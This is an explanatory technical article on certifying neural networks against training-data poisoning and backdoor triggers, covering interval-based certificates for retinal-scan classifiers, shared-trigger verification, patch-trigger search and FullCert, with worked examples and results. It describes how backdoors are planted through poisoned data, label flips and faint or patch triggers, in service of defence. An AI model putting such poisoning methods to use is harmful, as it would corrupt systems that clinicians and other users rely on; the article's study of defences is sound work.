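The right-hand side lets the attacker use a different model for each input. Suppose there is a positive example at x = 0.6 and a negative one at x = 0.4. The model with w = 0.8 and b = −0.6 gives the positive example a score of −0.12, and the model with w = 1.2 and b = −0.4 gives the negative example a score of 0.08, so each model misclassifies one example. No single model in the interval misclassifies both, because w is always positive and the larger input therefore gets the larger score. The worst model makes only one mistake on the two examples, but the bound allows two.

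The size of the gap between the two sides depends on the test set. An attacker who wants every diseased eye to look healthy can damage all those predictions by pushing the model in a single direction, so the two sides may be nearly equal. On a test set with both healthy and diseased eyes, pushing the model towards "healthy" also corrects some of its false alarms, so the gap is probably larger.

**Separate limits for each score.** Let fᵢᴸ and fᵢᵁ be the lower and upper limits of the score for class i, over all parameters in the interval and all inputs in V(x). Because the method computes these limits separately for each class, it allows the attacker to combine the lowest score for one class with the highest score for another, even if the two scores come from different models and different triggers. Suppose class A has the score u + 1 and class B has the score u, where poisoning can move u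 anywhere between −1 and 1. A always wins by exactly 1, but its limits are [0, 2] and those of B are [−1, 1], so the limits do not rule out a win for B. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would rule it out.

The limits themselves come from interval arithmetic and CROWN, so the repeated-variable effect loosens them further.

**Success whenever the limits cannot rule it out.** A class remains possible unless some other class is certain to score at least as high:

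S′ = {i : there is no class j with fⱼᴸ ≥ fᵢᵁ}.

If every class in S′ belongs to the safe set, the attack on this input fails and the input adds 0 to the bound. Otherwise the input adds 1, even if no known data set and trigger produce the bad prediction.

For example, a scan that shows drusen, which are deposits under the retina, might have limits of [2, 5] for drusen, [1, 3] for another disease and [−1, 1.5] for healthy. The lower limit for drusen is above the upper limit for healthy, so no permitted attack can make the model classify the eye as healthy, though it might still predict the wrong disease. The scan therefore counts as safe if S contains every disease, but as a success for the attacker if S contains only drusen.

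The bound on the attack's success rate is the share of test inputs that add 1. If 380 of 1,000 scans add 1, no permitted attack succeeds on more than 38% of the 1,000 scans. If S is set to the correct answer, the certified backdoor accuracy is then 62%.

### A trigger and a poisoned model together

The small classifier also shows how poison and trigger add up. Take a positive test input at x = 0.9. The lowest score in the parameter interval comes from the lowest w and the lowest b:

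0.8 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.12.

This is above 0, so every model in the interval answers "positive", and the certificate holds against targeted poisoning.

Now let the attacker also move x by up to t. The lowest score becomes

0.8 × (0.9 − t) − 0.6 = 0.12 − 0.8t,

which stays above 0 as long as t is less than 0.15. For the unpoisoned model the same calculation gives 0.9 − t − 0.5, so that model withstands every trigger smaller than 0.4.

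The possible poisoning has therefore reduced the certified tolerance from 0.4 to 0.15, but it may not have reduced the real tolerance. If w and b always moved together as described above, every model that the attacker could cause would still withstand triggers up to 0.4. The certified tolerance would be lower only because the certificate also covers pairs of w and b that no training run produces.

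The calculation also limits the tolerance that can be certified, here to at most 0.4. The parameter interval always contains the unpoisoned model, so no budget, however small, allows a certificate for a trigger that fools that model.

### Attack success as researchers usually measure it

The certified quantity is broader than the attack success rate that papers on backdoor attacks usually report. To measure that rate, researchers choose one trigger, add it to test inputs from outside the attacker's target class, and count how many the model assigns to that class.

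Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to label every triggered image as a 7. Out of 1,000 triggered images of other digits, the model labels 300 as 7s and mislabels another 200 as other digits, so the attack success rate is 30%. If S contains only the correct digit, the backdoor objective counts all 500 mistakes. To bound the 30% more closely, one can let S contain every digit except 7 and leave real 7s out of the test set. This is possible because the method treats each test input separately. With only two classes, an image from outside the target class can only be mislabelled as the target, so the distinction mostly disappears.

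The objective also includes mistakes the attack didn't cause. If a clean model is right on 80% of its test inputs, V(x) contains x, and S is the correct answer, the bound on the "success rate" can't fall below 20%.

The formula also does not require the model to work normally without the trigger, so it covers attackers who ruin the model openly. The bound is still sound, because this only enlarges the set of attacks, but a weak certificate may reflect attacks that any routine accuracy test would expose.

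All these differences raise the certified figure. As long as the attacker's trigger is in V(x), the usual success rate over the same test inputs cannot exceed the bound.

### Which triggers belong to the set

In their experiment, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues let V(x) be an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This covers faint noise, slight changes in brightness, and patterns that are faint enough. A pattern blended into the image at 10% strength can change a pixel by 0.1, so an ε of 0.01 would not cover it.

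It also excludes the small patch of pixels that many people consider a typical backdoor trigger. A white square on a black background changes each pixel it covers by 1. Including it would require ε = 1, and V(x) would then contain every possible image, so only a model that ignores its input could be certified.

The derivation does not depend on the shape of V(x), however, so a defender can choose a set that fits the patch. If the patch covers nine known pixels in a corner, each of those pixels gets the interval [0, 1] and all the others keep their exact values. Interval arithmetic handles this without change. If a 3 × 3 patch may appear anywhere in a 28 × 28 image, the defender can check each of the 26 × 26 = 676 positions separately. A single box covering all positions would not work, because it would allow every pixel to take any value between 0 and 1.

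Physical objects are harder to handle as triggers because their pixels depend on distance, angle and light. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues mention a backdoor that makes a lane-detection system misread lane markings when it sees a traffic cone. An ℓ∞ ball with a small ε gives no protection against such a trigger. One could instead define V(x) as all pictures of the same road with a cone somewhere in view, but the method would then need boxes that enclose them all without enclosing too much else.

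### Fine-tuning on scans that may be poisoned

The retinal scans come from OCTMNIST, a data set of 97,477 greyscale images with 784 pixels each. The four classes, one healthy and three diseased, differ a lot in size, and Sosnin, Müller and colleagues reduce the task to classifying scans as normal or abnormal.

Their network has two convolutional layers, which apply 16 and 32 small filters across the image, followed by a dense layer of 100 neurons, each of which receives all the outputs of the layer before. They first trained the whole network on every class except the rarest, drusen. They used a robust training method that Wicker and colleagues published in 2022, so that small changes to an image would have little effect on the network during the next stage.

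In the next stage, fine-tuning, they added the drusen scans as a new kind of abnormal image, assumed that an attacker might have poisoned some of them, and trained only the dense part of the network. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. A clinic might be in this position if it trusts its own model and old data but gets scans of a rare disease from elsewhere.

Several of these choices help the certificate. The convolutional layers stay fixed, so their weights are known exactly and only the dense part needs intervals. If an attacker changes only labels, the inputs to the dense part are also known exactly. The step size is 0.05/(1 + 5n), which falls to a sixth when n goes from 0 to 1, and smaller steps slow the growth of the intervals.

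The certificate also assumes that the starting weights and the old scans are clean, which narrows what it covers. If somebody had tampered with the pre-training data, the parameter interval would not contain the models that other versions of that tampering could have produced.

### How much poisoning the certificate withstands

Without poison, fine-tuning raised the accuracy on drusen scans from about 50% to over 80%. The accuracy before fine-tuning is a natural benchmark for the certificate. If the certified accuracy is higher, the new data is worth using even in the worst case; if not, the clinic can't rule out that the old model would be better.

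When the attacker could change only the images, each pixel by up to 0.02, the certified accuracy fell to the level of the old model at about 500 altered scans per batch, or 17% of the drusen scans in a batch. When the attacker could change only the labels, it fell to that level at about 600, or 20%.

It is somewhat surprising that the two numbers are so close. On a toy problem with two-dimensional points and a network of 128 hidden neurons, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that five flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as fifty slightly moved points. They explain that a flipped label introduces an interval from 0 to 1, which is much wider than the interval for a small change to the input. The label attacker doesn't have this advantage with the scans, probably because all 784 pixels can move at once and the resulting uncertainty passes through two convolutional layers before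 it reaches the weights being trained.

For an attacker who may replace both images and labels with anything, the bounds were weaker, as one would expect. This setting requires gradient clipping. (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues write that increasing the clipping limit κ gives a higher certified accuracy. By their own formula, a larger κ gives each inserted example more influence, so they presumably mean heavier clipping, which is a smaller κ.)

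The paper describes the batches in two ways. In the main text they are half drusen scans and half old data, but in the appendix with the experimental details they are 30% new data and 70% old. With 30%, a batch would contain 1,800 drusen scans, and 600 flipped labels would be a third of them instead of a fifth. The even split is more likely to be right, because the 20% in the main text is based on it and the description of a separate attack also gives 3,000 scans of each kind. The sentence about 30% and 70% may be left over from the first version of the paper, where it appeared next to a batch size of 10,000.

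### Comparison with actual attacks

To compare the certificate with real damage, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues relabelled a random subset of the drusen scans as healthy and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped significantly but stayed above the certified minimum.

The drop shows that mislabelled scans are a real danger in this setting. The gap between the attacked accuracy and the certified accuracy is harder to interpret, because an attacker who flips labels at random uses none of the knowledge that the certificate assumes an attacker has, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Choosing the most damaging scans would probably lower the accuracy further.

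They also tried to spoil a single prediction, using the household electricity data. In every batch, the attacker replaced the inputs of some examples with those of one target example and gave each copy a random label, so that the model would struggle to learn the right answer. In a second variant, the attacker inserted copies of the target with its true label, which made the model learn it faster than usual. In both cases, the loss on the target stayed well within the computed limits.

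None of these attacks used a trigger, so there is no measured backdoor attack to compare with the certified backdoor accuracy on the retinal scans.

### A weakness that does not come from poisoning

In the backdoor experiment, the same ε limited the changes to the training images and to the test image. The certified backdoor accuracy fell as the attacker's budget grew, but it was already low with no poisoning. An ε of 0.009 was enough to push it below 50%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is a change of just over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too small to see.

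With no poisoned examples, the parameter interval shrinks to a single point, the model that clean training produces. Abstract Gradient Training then adds no looseness, and the budget for the training data has no effect. The only remaining question is whether a small change to a test image can fool an ordinary trained network. This is the problem of adversarial examples, which researchers have studied for years.

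Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. If a score weights each of 784 pixels by either 0.1 or −0.1, moving every pixel by 0.009 in the most harmful direction changes the score by about 0.7, even though each pixel contributes only 0.0009.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues conclude that the model is highly susceptible to such changes. The figure alone does not establish this, because the interval and CROWN bounds may be too loose. The paper does not report an attack on the unpoisoned network, which would help settle the matter because every scan it flipped would show a real weakness. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues say that tighter verification at test time could give stronger guarantees, which would help if the bounds are loose but not if the network is fragile.

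If the network really is that fragile, the attacker doesn't need a backdoor, because changing every pixel of a scan by 0.009 could mislead even the clean model. A model that always gave the same answer would do better by this measure, at least on a test set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased eyes, where it would be right half the time regardless of any trigger.

Without poisoning, certified backdoor accuracy is already below 50% at this ε. Adding poison can only lower it, because every parameter interval contains the unpoisoned model. The certified accuracy with poisoning depends on both the poison and the trigger, so the drop from the unpoisoned case better indicates what the poison adds. However, part of that drop may come from the looseness of the parameter interval.

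A better certificate for these scans would therefore have to begin with the test-time part, because tightening the training intervals alone could not raise the certified backdoor accuracy above its level without poison. A defender could train the network to withstand small input changes more reliably or, without retraining, check the finished parameter interval with a tighter method. A smaller trigger set would also help if the defender has good reason to believe attackers will use a particular kind of trigger, such as a patch in a known position.

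## One trigger shared by all inputs: certifying a finished network

Most real backdoors use the same trigger for every input. A per-input bound, like the one for the retinal scans, does not account for this, so a certificate that does can prove more about the same network.

Suppose a test set contains two inputs, A and B, and the trigger shifts an input by some amount δ between −0.15 and 0.15. The network gets A wrong only if δ is at least 0.1, and B only if δ is at most −0.1. A bound computed separately for each input allows a different shift for each, so both can be fooled and the bound on the attack's success rate is 100%. But a shared trigger applies the same δ to both inputs, and no δ meets both conditions, so the attacker can fool at most one input and the success rate is at most 50%.

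A certificate that uses this constraint has to consider many inputs together, which takes a lot of computation. The main published methods save computation elsewhere by starting from a finished network with known weights and ignoring how it was trained.

### One shift in the formulas of all images

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, certify networks against any single change that an attacker adds to every image, as long as it changes no pixel by more than ε. The change may be a backdoor trigger or noise that the attacker computed from the finished network. The certificate is a lower bound on the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the worst such change.

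For each image i and each wrong class j, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The network is right if all the margins are positive. A relaxation of the same family as CROWN gives a linear lower bound on each margin,

margin ≥ aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ for every permitted δ,

where δ now lists the changes to all the pixels and aᵢⱼ holds a weight for each of them. Per-input methods next insert the worst δ for that image, which leaves the single number bᵢⱼ − ε × (sum of the absolute weights). This discards the information about which δ was the worst. Zeng and colleagues keep the formula instead, so that the same unknown δ appears in the formulas of all images.

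A mixed-integer program then gives each image a variable qᵢ, which equals 1 if all of the image's formulas are positive at the chosen δ and 0 otherwise. The program searches for the δ that minimises the average of the qᵢ. In the example, let the margin of A be 0.1 − δ and that of B be 0.1 + δ. If the worst shift is chosen separately for each image, both margins are −0.05. In the joint program, both variables could be 0 only if δ ≥ 0.1 and δ ≤ −0.1, which is impossible, so at least one of them is 1.

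The program also needs whole-number variables to pick out the most dangerous wrong class for each image. With 100 images and ten classes, that makes 1,000 such variables, however large the network is. Encoding the network exactly would require, for every image, a number of whole-number variables proportional to the number of neurons. But the linear formulas that avoid this encoding may lie far below the true margins, and solving the program exactly cannot close that gap.

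### From a batch to the whole population

The program covers only the images in the batch. To extend the result, Zeng and colleagues assume that the n images are independent random draws from the population that the network will meet. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy on that population, under any permitted shared trigger, is then at least the certified share in the batch minus t, where t solves

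(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

Subtracting t from the program's minimum is safe even though the program chooses its trigger after seeing the batch. The proof uses the trigger δ* that does the most damage in the whole population. This trigger doesn't depend on which images were drawn, so the certified share of the batch at δ* exceeds the population's share by more than t only with probability ξ. The program's minimum is no higher than its value at δ*, so the same bound holds for the minimum.

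At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. Using 1,000 images of handwritten digits, Zeng and colleagues obtained a lower limit of 84.73% for a network when an attacker could change the images' pixels by up to 6/255.

### How much the shared trigger gains

They tested three convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and two residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some networks had ordinary training. Others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. A selection of the results, averaged over three runs with 100 random images, shows the certified backdoor accuracy without any allowance for poisoning:

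| Network | Training | ε | Separate triggers | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small (digits) | ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Conv-small (digits) | ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Conv-4-layer (digits) | ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Conv-4-layer (digits) | adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Conv-big (digits) | ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Conv-big (digits) | ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
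| ResNet-2B (photographs) | adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-4B (photographs) | adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain is 12.7 points. Where the per-input bound is already near 95%, few images are left to certify. Sharing the trigger also did not help where the per-input bound is 0%, because for some single δ the formulas fail to certify any image. Zeng and colleagues suspect that loose bounds explain the largest network's poor results. None of the three universal attacks they ran on the adversarially trained digit networks pushed accuracy below the certified bound.

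They also poisoned 20% of a training set with a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 5/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy dropped steeply before ε reached 5/255, while a clean network's did not. With a conventional visible patch, whose pixels can change by the full 255/255, the certificate did not distinguish the poisoned network from the clean one.

For such patches they propose a detection test instead. A defender trains ten networks adversarially on the suspect data and computes the certified rate for each class on images of random noise. In their experiments only the attacker's target class had a high rate, and the rate rose with the amount of poison. This is useful evidence about a data set, but there is no proof that the test would detect every backdoor.

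### Ruling out a patch

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) deal directly with visible patches. Their trigger is a 3 × 3 pixel square whose contents and position can be anything but must be the same for every image. They try to show that no such patch makes the network assign a chosen target label to at least a given share of images, such as 90%.

The method draws a few test images at random, say five, and tries to prove that no patch sends all five to the target label. For each patch position, it treats the nine pixels as unknowns shared by all five images. DeepPoly, a relaxation much like CROWN, turns "this image receives the target label" into linear conditions on those unknowns. If a solver finds that no values satisfy the conditions for all five images, no patch in that position can send all five to the target label.

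A patch with a success rate of 90% would work on five random images at once with a probability of at least 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If such a patch exists, the proof can succeed for at most 41% of random sets of five. If the proof succeeds clearly more often, no such patch exists. The method keeps drawing sets until a statistical test, with error rates set at 1%, gives a result. For one small network, ruling out such a patch took 95 sets for target label 0 and 188 for label 2. Loose relaxations do less harm here than usual, since the proof may fail for many of the sets without changing the result.

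Pham and Sun ran this test on six digit-recognition networks with either three hidden layers of 10 neurons or five of 50. They ruled out a patch with a 90% success rate for all ten target labels on three of the networks and for nine labels on a fourth. One of the five-layer networks took almost six hours. Ruling out a success rate of 80% requires more sets, and several of those runs hit the time limit. The results are statistical, and a network that passes at 90% may still have a patch that works 85% of the time.

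They proved less for larger networks. For each of 51 networks, some with 1,024 neurons per layer, they took the first 100 test images, removed those that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target label, and checked whether any single patch could fool all the rest. They proved that no such patch exists for 455 of the 510 pairs of network and target label. One image that resists every patch is enough for such a proof, so it rules out only a patch that fools all of those images.

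When the proof fails, the method searches for a working patch. Pham and Sun tried to plant a white square as a trigger in 45 networks by poisoning, and succeeded in 33. The search recovered the exact square in all 33. In a network trained on clean data, it also found patches for two target labels with a success rate of at least 80%, so a network can have something that works like a backdoor even if nobody planted it.

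### Later work

Zeng and colleagues compute the linear formulas for each image separately before combining them. When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, its lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, but their method chooses that slope without considering the other images. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose the slopes for several images jointly. For two images, they look for a weighted average of the two formulas that stays at or above zero for every shared δ, which rules out a trigger that pushes both margins below zero. In the example, equal weights give ½(0.1 − δ) + ½(0.1 + δ) = 0.1 for every δ. They then adjust the slopes to raise the lowest value of the average, and report substantially tighter bounds than Zeng's method.

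A network can also be trained to be easier to certify. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train the network to classify each image correctly under changes that fool other images in its batch, leaving out the change that fools the image itself. This constrains the network less than training against a separate change for each image, and ordinary accuracy was up to 10.3 percentage points higher than with existing certified training. Certified accuracy was 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for adversarial training against shared changes.

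More recent theory shows why exact answers are hard to get. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers whether a ReLU network has a patch, with pixel values from a finite list, that forces the target class on *every* permitted input. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above ordinary robustness checking in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no method can solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks. The extra difficulty comes from asking whether some trigger works for all inputs. Pham and Sun avoid it by testing only a handful of known images, which is also why their guarantee is statistical. Wurm's result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier.

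Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its numerical precision, rather than by the input.

### One network only

All these methods certify a single trained network against triggers. They do not determine which other networks poisoning could have produced, so a developer cannot use them to find out how much poisoning the training process would withstand.

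This drawback matters less to somebody who has only the finished network. The certificate requires no access to the training data and no assumptions about starting values or data order, and it holds even if the attacker edited the weights directly. It misses targeted poisoning, because the input the attacker chose may not be in the test sample. *PECAN* (2023) extends test-time certificates to poisoned training by applying them to several networks trained on separate parts of the data.

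### Adding a parameter interval

No published certificate appears to combine a shared trigger with the parameter interval of Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, although the basic construction looks straightforward.

One would first compute the parameter interval, then find linear formulas in δ that hold for every model in it, and put these formulas into Zeng's program. The bound would be sound because the interval would contain every model the attacker could produce.

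The small classifier with the score wx + b, where w lies in [0.8, 1.2] and b in [−0.6, −0.4], shows how assuming a shared trigger can tighten the bound. Suppose a positive example is at 0.9, a negative one is at 0.2, and the trigger shifts inputs by δ, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. Over all models in the interval, the lowest score of the positive example is 0.12 + 0.8δ, which reaches 0 at δ = −0.15. The highest score of the negative example is −0.16 + 1.2δ, which rises above 0 only when δ exceeds about 0.13. A per-input bound counts both examples as possible failures, but no single δ can cause both, so requiring a shared trigger lowers the bound on the error rate from 100% to 50%.

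In a deep network the gain may be smaller. When a parameter interval is wide, the extended CROWN algorithm replaces many of its lines with constants, which do not contain δ. If this happened to every neuron, the shared-trigger bound would equal the per-input bound.

The construction would still let the attacker use a different model for each input. To require the same model for all inputs, the program would have to treat the weights as unknowns. The weights would then multiply other unknowns, so the constraints would no longer be linear. Wurm proves that exact verification with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is true even for networks without ReLUs and for very narrow weight intervals. A certificate that shares the model across inputs would therefore need a further relaxation for the products of unknowns.

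The retinal scans would be a natural first test, since their certified backdoor accuracy was low even without poisoning. They have only two classes, and a shared change that makes diseased eyes look healthy will often push healthy eyes further towards the correct class, so the gain could be larger than on the digits.

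## FullCert: small changes to every training image and to the test image

The retinal-scan certificate covers poison and trigger together, but it limits how many scans in each batch the attacker may alter. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) drops that limit. The attacker may slightly alter every training input and the test input, changing each feature by at most ε in a training input and ε′ in the test input. The attacker may not change the labels.

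### The joint condition

With the data sets T(D) and the trigger set V(x) defined by these limits, FullCert certifies the prediction for x if

f(M(D′), x*) = y for every D′ in T(D) and every x* in V(x),

where y is the correct label. This is the backdoor condition used for the retinal scans, with a safe set that holds only the correct answer. Setting ε′ = 0 leaves targeted poisoning, and setting ε = 0 leaves adversarial examples against a cleanly trained model.

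An attacker might add a faint texture to every training photograph of a cat, then add the same texture to a photograph of a dog so that the model classifies it as a cat. The condition covers this attack if the texture changes no pixel by more than ε in training or ε′ at test time. The texture may fill the whole image and differ from one image to the next.

The threat model excludes a small white patch, for the same reason as with the retinal scans. It also excludes attacks that flip labels, even a single one. The attacker cannot insert or delete points, since every data set in T(D) has the same number of points as the original.

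### Training and prediction as one function

FullCert treats training and prediction as a single function that takes the training set and a test input and returns a class. It unrolls this function into a chain of simple steps: each layer, the loss, each gradient and each parameter update. It then runs an interval version of each step in order, much as Abstract Gradient Training does with plain intervals. Computer scientists developed this technique, called abstract interpretation, to prove properties of programs.

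Standard machine-learning libraries compute gradients only for single numbers, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote a library, BoundFlow, that computes them for intervals. Training a two-layer network on a toy data set took 7.6 seconds with BoundFlow, compared with 0.5 seconds with its standard counterpart, and one pass over a set of handwritten digits took 2 seconds instead of 0.38.

**Rump's product.** Multiplying intervals by their endpoints means comparing four products for every pair of numbers, which is slow for large matrices. FullCert instead stores each interval as a centre m and a radius r, and uses a formula that Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, analysed:

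centre = m₁ × m₂,

radius = (|m₁| + r₁) × r₂ + r₁ × |m₂|.

In the earlier example, [1, 2] × [−1, 3], the intervals have centres 1.5 and 1 and radii 0.5 and 2. The formula gives the product a centre of 1.5 and a radius of (1.5 + 0.5) × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, which is the interval [−3, 6]. The exact range is [−2, 6]. The formula's lower bound is looser because its interval must be symmetric around 1.5, and the exact range is not.

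Rump proves that the computed radius is never more than 1.5 times the exact one. The product [0, 2] × [0, 2] reaches this limit, since the formula gives [−2, 4] instead of [0, 4]. A ReLU output and a weight could easily have such intervals. For narrow intervals the excess is negligible. If each input's radius is at most 1% of its centre, the computed radius is at most 0.5% too large. Rump also found that the excess did not build up over a chain of operations, but he warns against using the format for calculations that combine many very wide intervals, which may happen late in certified training.

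In return, the formula works on whole matrices and needs only three ordinary matrix products, for which computers have very fast routines. Rump's full algorithm needs a fourth because it computes the centre twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, to enclose the rounding error. (A slower algorithm in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* uses nine products and lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18.) BoundFlow runs on PyTorch, which does not offer this control over rounding. The proofs are sound on paper, but rounding errors could in principle lead the program to certify something false. Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

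With more than two classes, the loss uses the logarithm of a softmax probability, exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all classes, where z_c is the score of class c. FullCert bounds this probability using the same value of z_c in the numerator and the denominator. Bounding the two separately would let z_c take a different value in each, and this repeated-variable effect loosens the limit. For example, with two classes and scores between −1 and 1, separate bounds give an upper limit of 3.7, although a probability can't exceed 1. FullCert's upper limit is 0.88, which is attained when z_c is 1 and the other score is −1.

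Computing these limits can also exceed the range of the usual 32-bit arithmetic, in which exp(z) overflows when z exceeds about 88 and becomes 0 when z falls below about −104. Ordinary training avoids this by subtracting the largest score from every score before exponentiating, which does not change the probabilities. In the interval version, the largest score may differ between the two limits, because one combines the lowest z_c with the highest rival scores and the other does the reverse. FullCert therefore subtracts a different number in each.

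### Why the intervals grow

Lorenz and colleagues also examine whether training on intervals can converge. They assume a convex loss with a single optimum, non-zero gradients everywhere else, bounded gradients, a decreasing step size, and the whole data set in every batch. Their argument is a proof sketch, and neural networks do not satisfy its assumptions, but it gives two separate reasons why training may fail to converge.

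FullCert's convergence analysis begins with a hypothetical certifier that computes the exact set of reachable parameters. This certifier converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on every permitted data set. If interval training fails even though gradient descent would converge on all of those data sets, the failure is due to the relaxation rather than the poisoning.

For ordinary training, the sketch follows the squared distance from the parameter to the optimum θ*, written h = (θ − θ*)². One step with step size λ and gradient g changes it by

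−2λ(θ − θ*)g + λ²g².

The gradient of a convex loss points away from the optimum, so (θ − θ*)g is positive and the first term reduces the distance. The assumptions on gradients and step sizes limit the second term.

With intervals, the product (θ − θ*)g is certain to be positive only while the parameter interval does not overlap the possible optima. For example, the loss (θ − 1)² has its optimum at 1 and gradient 2(θ − 1). With a step size of 0.1, if θ lies in [0.8, 0.9], the gradient lies in [−0.4, −0.2] and the next interval is [0.82, 0.94], which is wider but has both ends closer to the optimum. If θ lies in [0.9, 1.2], the gradient lies in [−0.2, 0.4] and the next interval is [0.86, 1.22], which has both ends farther from the optimum. Real training would move 0.9 to 0.92 and 1.2 to 1.16, so every real model gets closer to the optimum while the interval widens in both directions.

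The other cause, already visible in the four-point example, is that every subtraction widens the interval. After each update

new radius = old radius + λ × (radius of the gradient).

The radius can never shrink, whatever the loss. The same group's later method, *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), bounds each update as a whole, which lets its intervals shrink.

Lorenz and colleagues recommend few training steps and a small step size, so that the interval does not reach the optimum too early. These recommendations conflict, since a smaller step size usually requires more steps. In their test on toy data with ε = 0.01, certified accuracy was 71% at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% at 1.0, and 72% at 10. They attribute the rise to faster training, which leaves less time for looseness to accumulate. But the test set has only 200 points, so the rise amounts to eight of them, and at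 this ε the results from different random starting values had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The test therefore can't establish which step size is best.

### Certified accuracy on small data sets

The toy data set, Two-Moons, consists of two interlocking half circles of points in a plane, one for each class. Lorenz and colleagues trained on 1,000 points. Their second data set, MNIST 1/7, contains only the handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. In the main experiments they used three-layer networks, batches of 100 and up to 100 passes through the data. They set both ε and ε′ to 0.001 for Two-Moons and to 0.0001 for MNIST 1/7.

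When training started from random parameters, FullCert certified 75% of the test points on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits. Always predicting the same class would be right on about half of either set, so the 60% is a small gain, especially since even the linear classifier of Steinhardt and colleagues separated 1s from 7s easily.

Certified accuracy rose when Lorenz and colleagues pretrained the network on 100 clean examples. Networks that were more accurate before certified training had higher final results, but certified training added less and less as the starting accuracy approached its ceiling. As with the retinal scans, the guarantee assumes that the pretraining data is clean.

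A separate series shows how the certificate weakens as ε grows. It uses two-layer networks on Two-Moons, averaged over ten random starts. The table adds FullCert results that Lorenz and colleagues published with *MIBP-Cert*, for two-layer networks that classify iris flowers by species and breast tumours as benign or malignant:

| Data set | ε | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% |
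| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% |
| Two-Moons | 0.1 | 36.7% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% |
| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% |
| Iris, three species | 0 | 84% |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% |

The rows with ε = 0 give the ordinary accuracy. On the tumour data, certified accuracy is 12 points lower than this at ε = 0.001 and 57 points lower at ε = 0.01. Two-Moons has no such row, but an attacker limited to ε = 0.0001 can do very little, so ordinary accuracy is probably close to 84%. The average at ε = 0.1 is lower than the accuracy of always predicting the same class. Some of those runs failed to converge while others did better, and the standard deviation was almost 15 points.

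The number of features matters as well as ε. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the steep fall on the tumour data to its larger number of features, each of which the attacker can change. An image has hundreds of features, which helps explain why the digits needed such a small ε.

### A fortieth of a brightness step

Lorenz and colleagues describe the changes they allow as imperceptible. This is true for the digits, but it understates how small the changes are. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an ε of 0.0001 is about one fortieth of a single brightness step in an ordinary image file. On the other common scales, it would be an even smaller fraction.

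Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the smallest change an attacker can make to a pixel is 39 times the permitted amount. An attacker who supplies training images as ordinary files therefore cannot make any change within this budget. The certificate is meaningful only if someone can alter the pixel values after the file has been read, or if tiny numerical differences arise by accident.

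Changes to training images can do harm even if rounding removes them when the images are stored, as Koh and Liang's did. But such changes can be as large as half a rounding step of 1/255, which is about 20 times FullCert's ε. Zeng and colleagues planted a faint backdoor pattern with a strength of 5/255, almost 200 times ε, so the certificate does not cover it.

Part of the difficulty comes from the length of training. FullCert's digit experiment allowed for close to 10,000 parameter updates, whereas Sosnin, Müller and colleagues used three in theirs. FullCert's intervals could grow over many more updates, so its small ε does not by itself show that it is the weaker method.

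### All points slightly, or a few points far

The budgets also differ in kind, and neither contains the other. FullCert's attacker can move every point a little, while the attacker in most of the experiments by Sosnin, Müller and colleagues can move some points further, relabel them or replace them.

Only the first kind of budget covers "unlearnable examples", an attack in which people who do not want a model to learn from their photographs add faint noise to all of them before publishing. If these photographs make up the whole training set, a certificate for 100 altered images does not apply, however much it allows each image to change. FullCert's condition covers the attack if the noise stays within ε. A camera calibration error that slightly brightens every picture would be a harmless-looking case of the same kind.

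FullCert does not cover an attacker who relabels ten spam messages as legitimate, whatever the value of ε, because it assumes the labels are fixed. A certificate for ten flipped labels does cover this attack. FullCert also does not cover replacing ten images with images of something else, unless ε is large enough to turn any image into any other.

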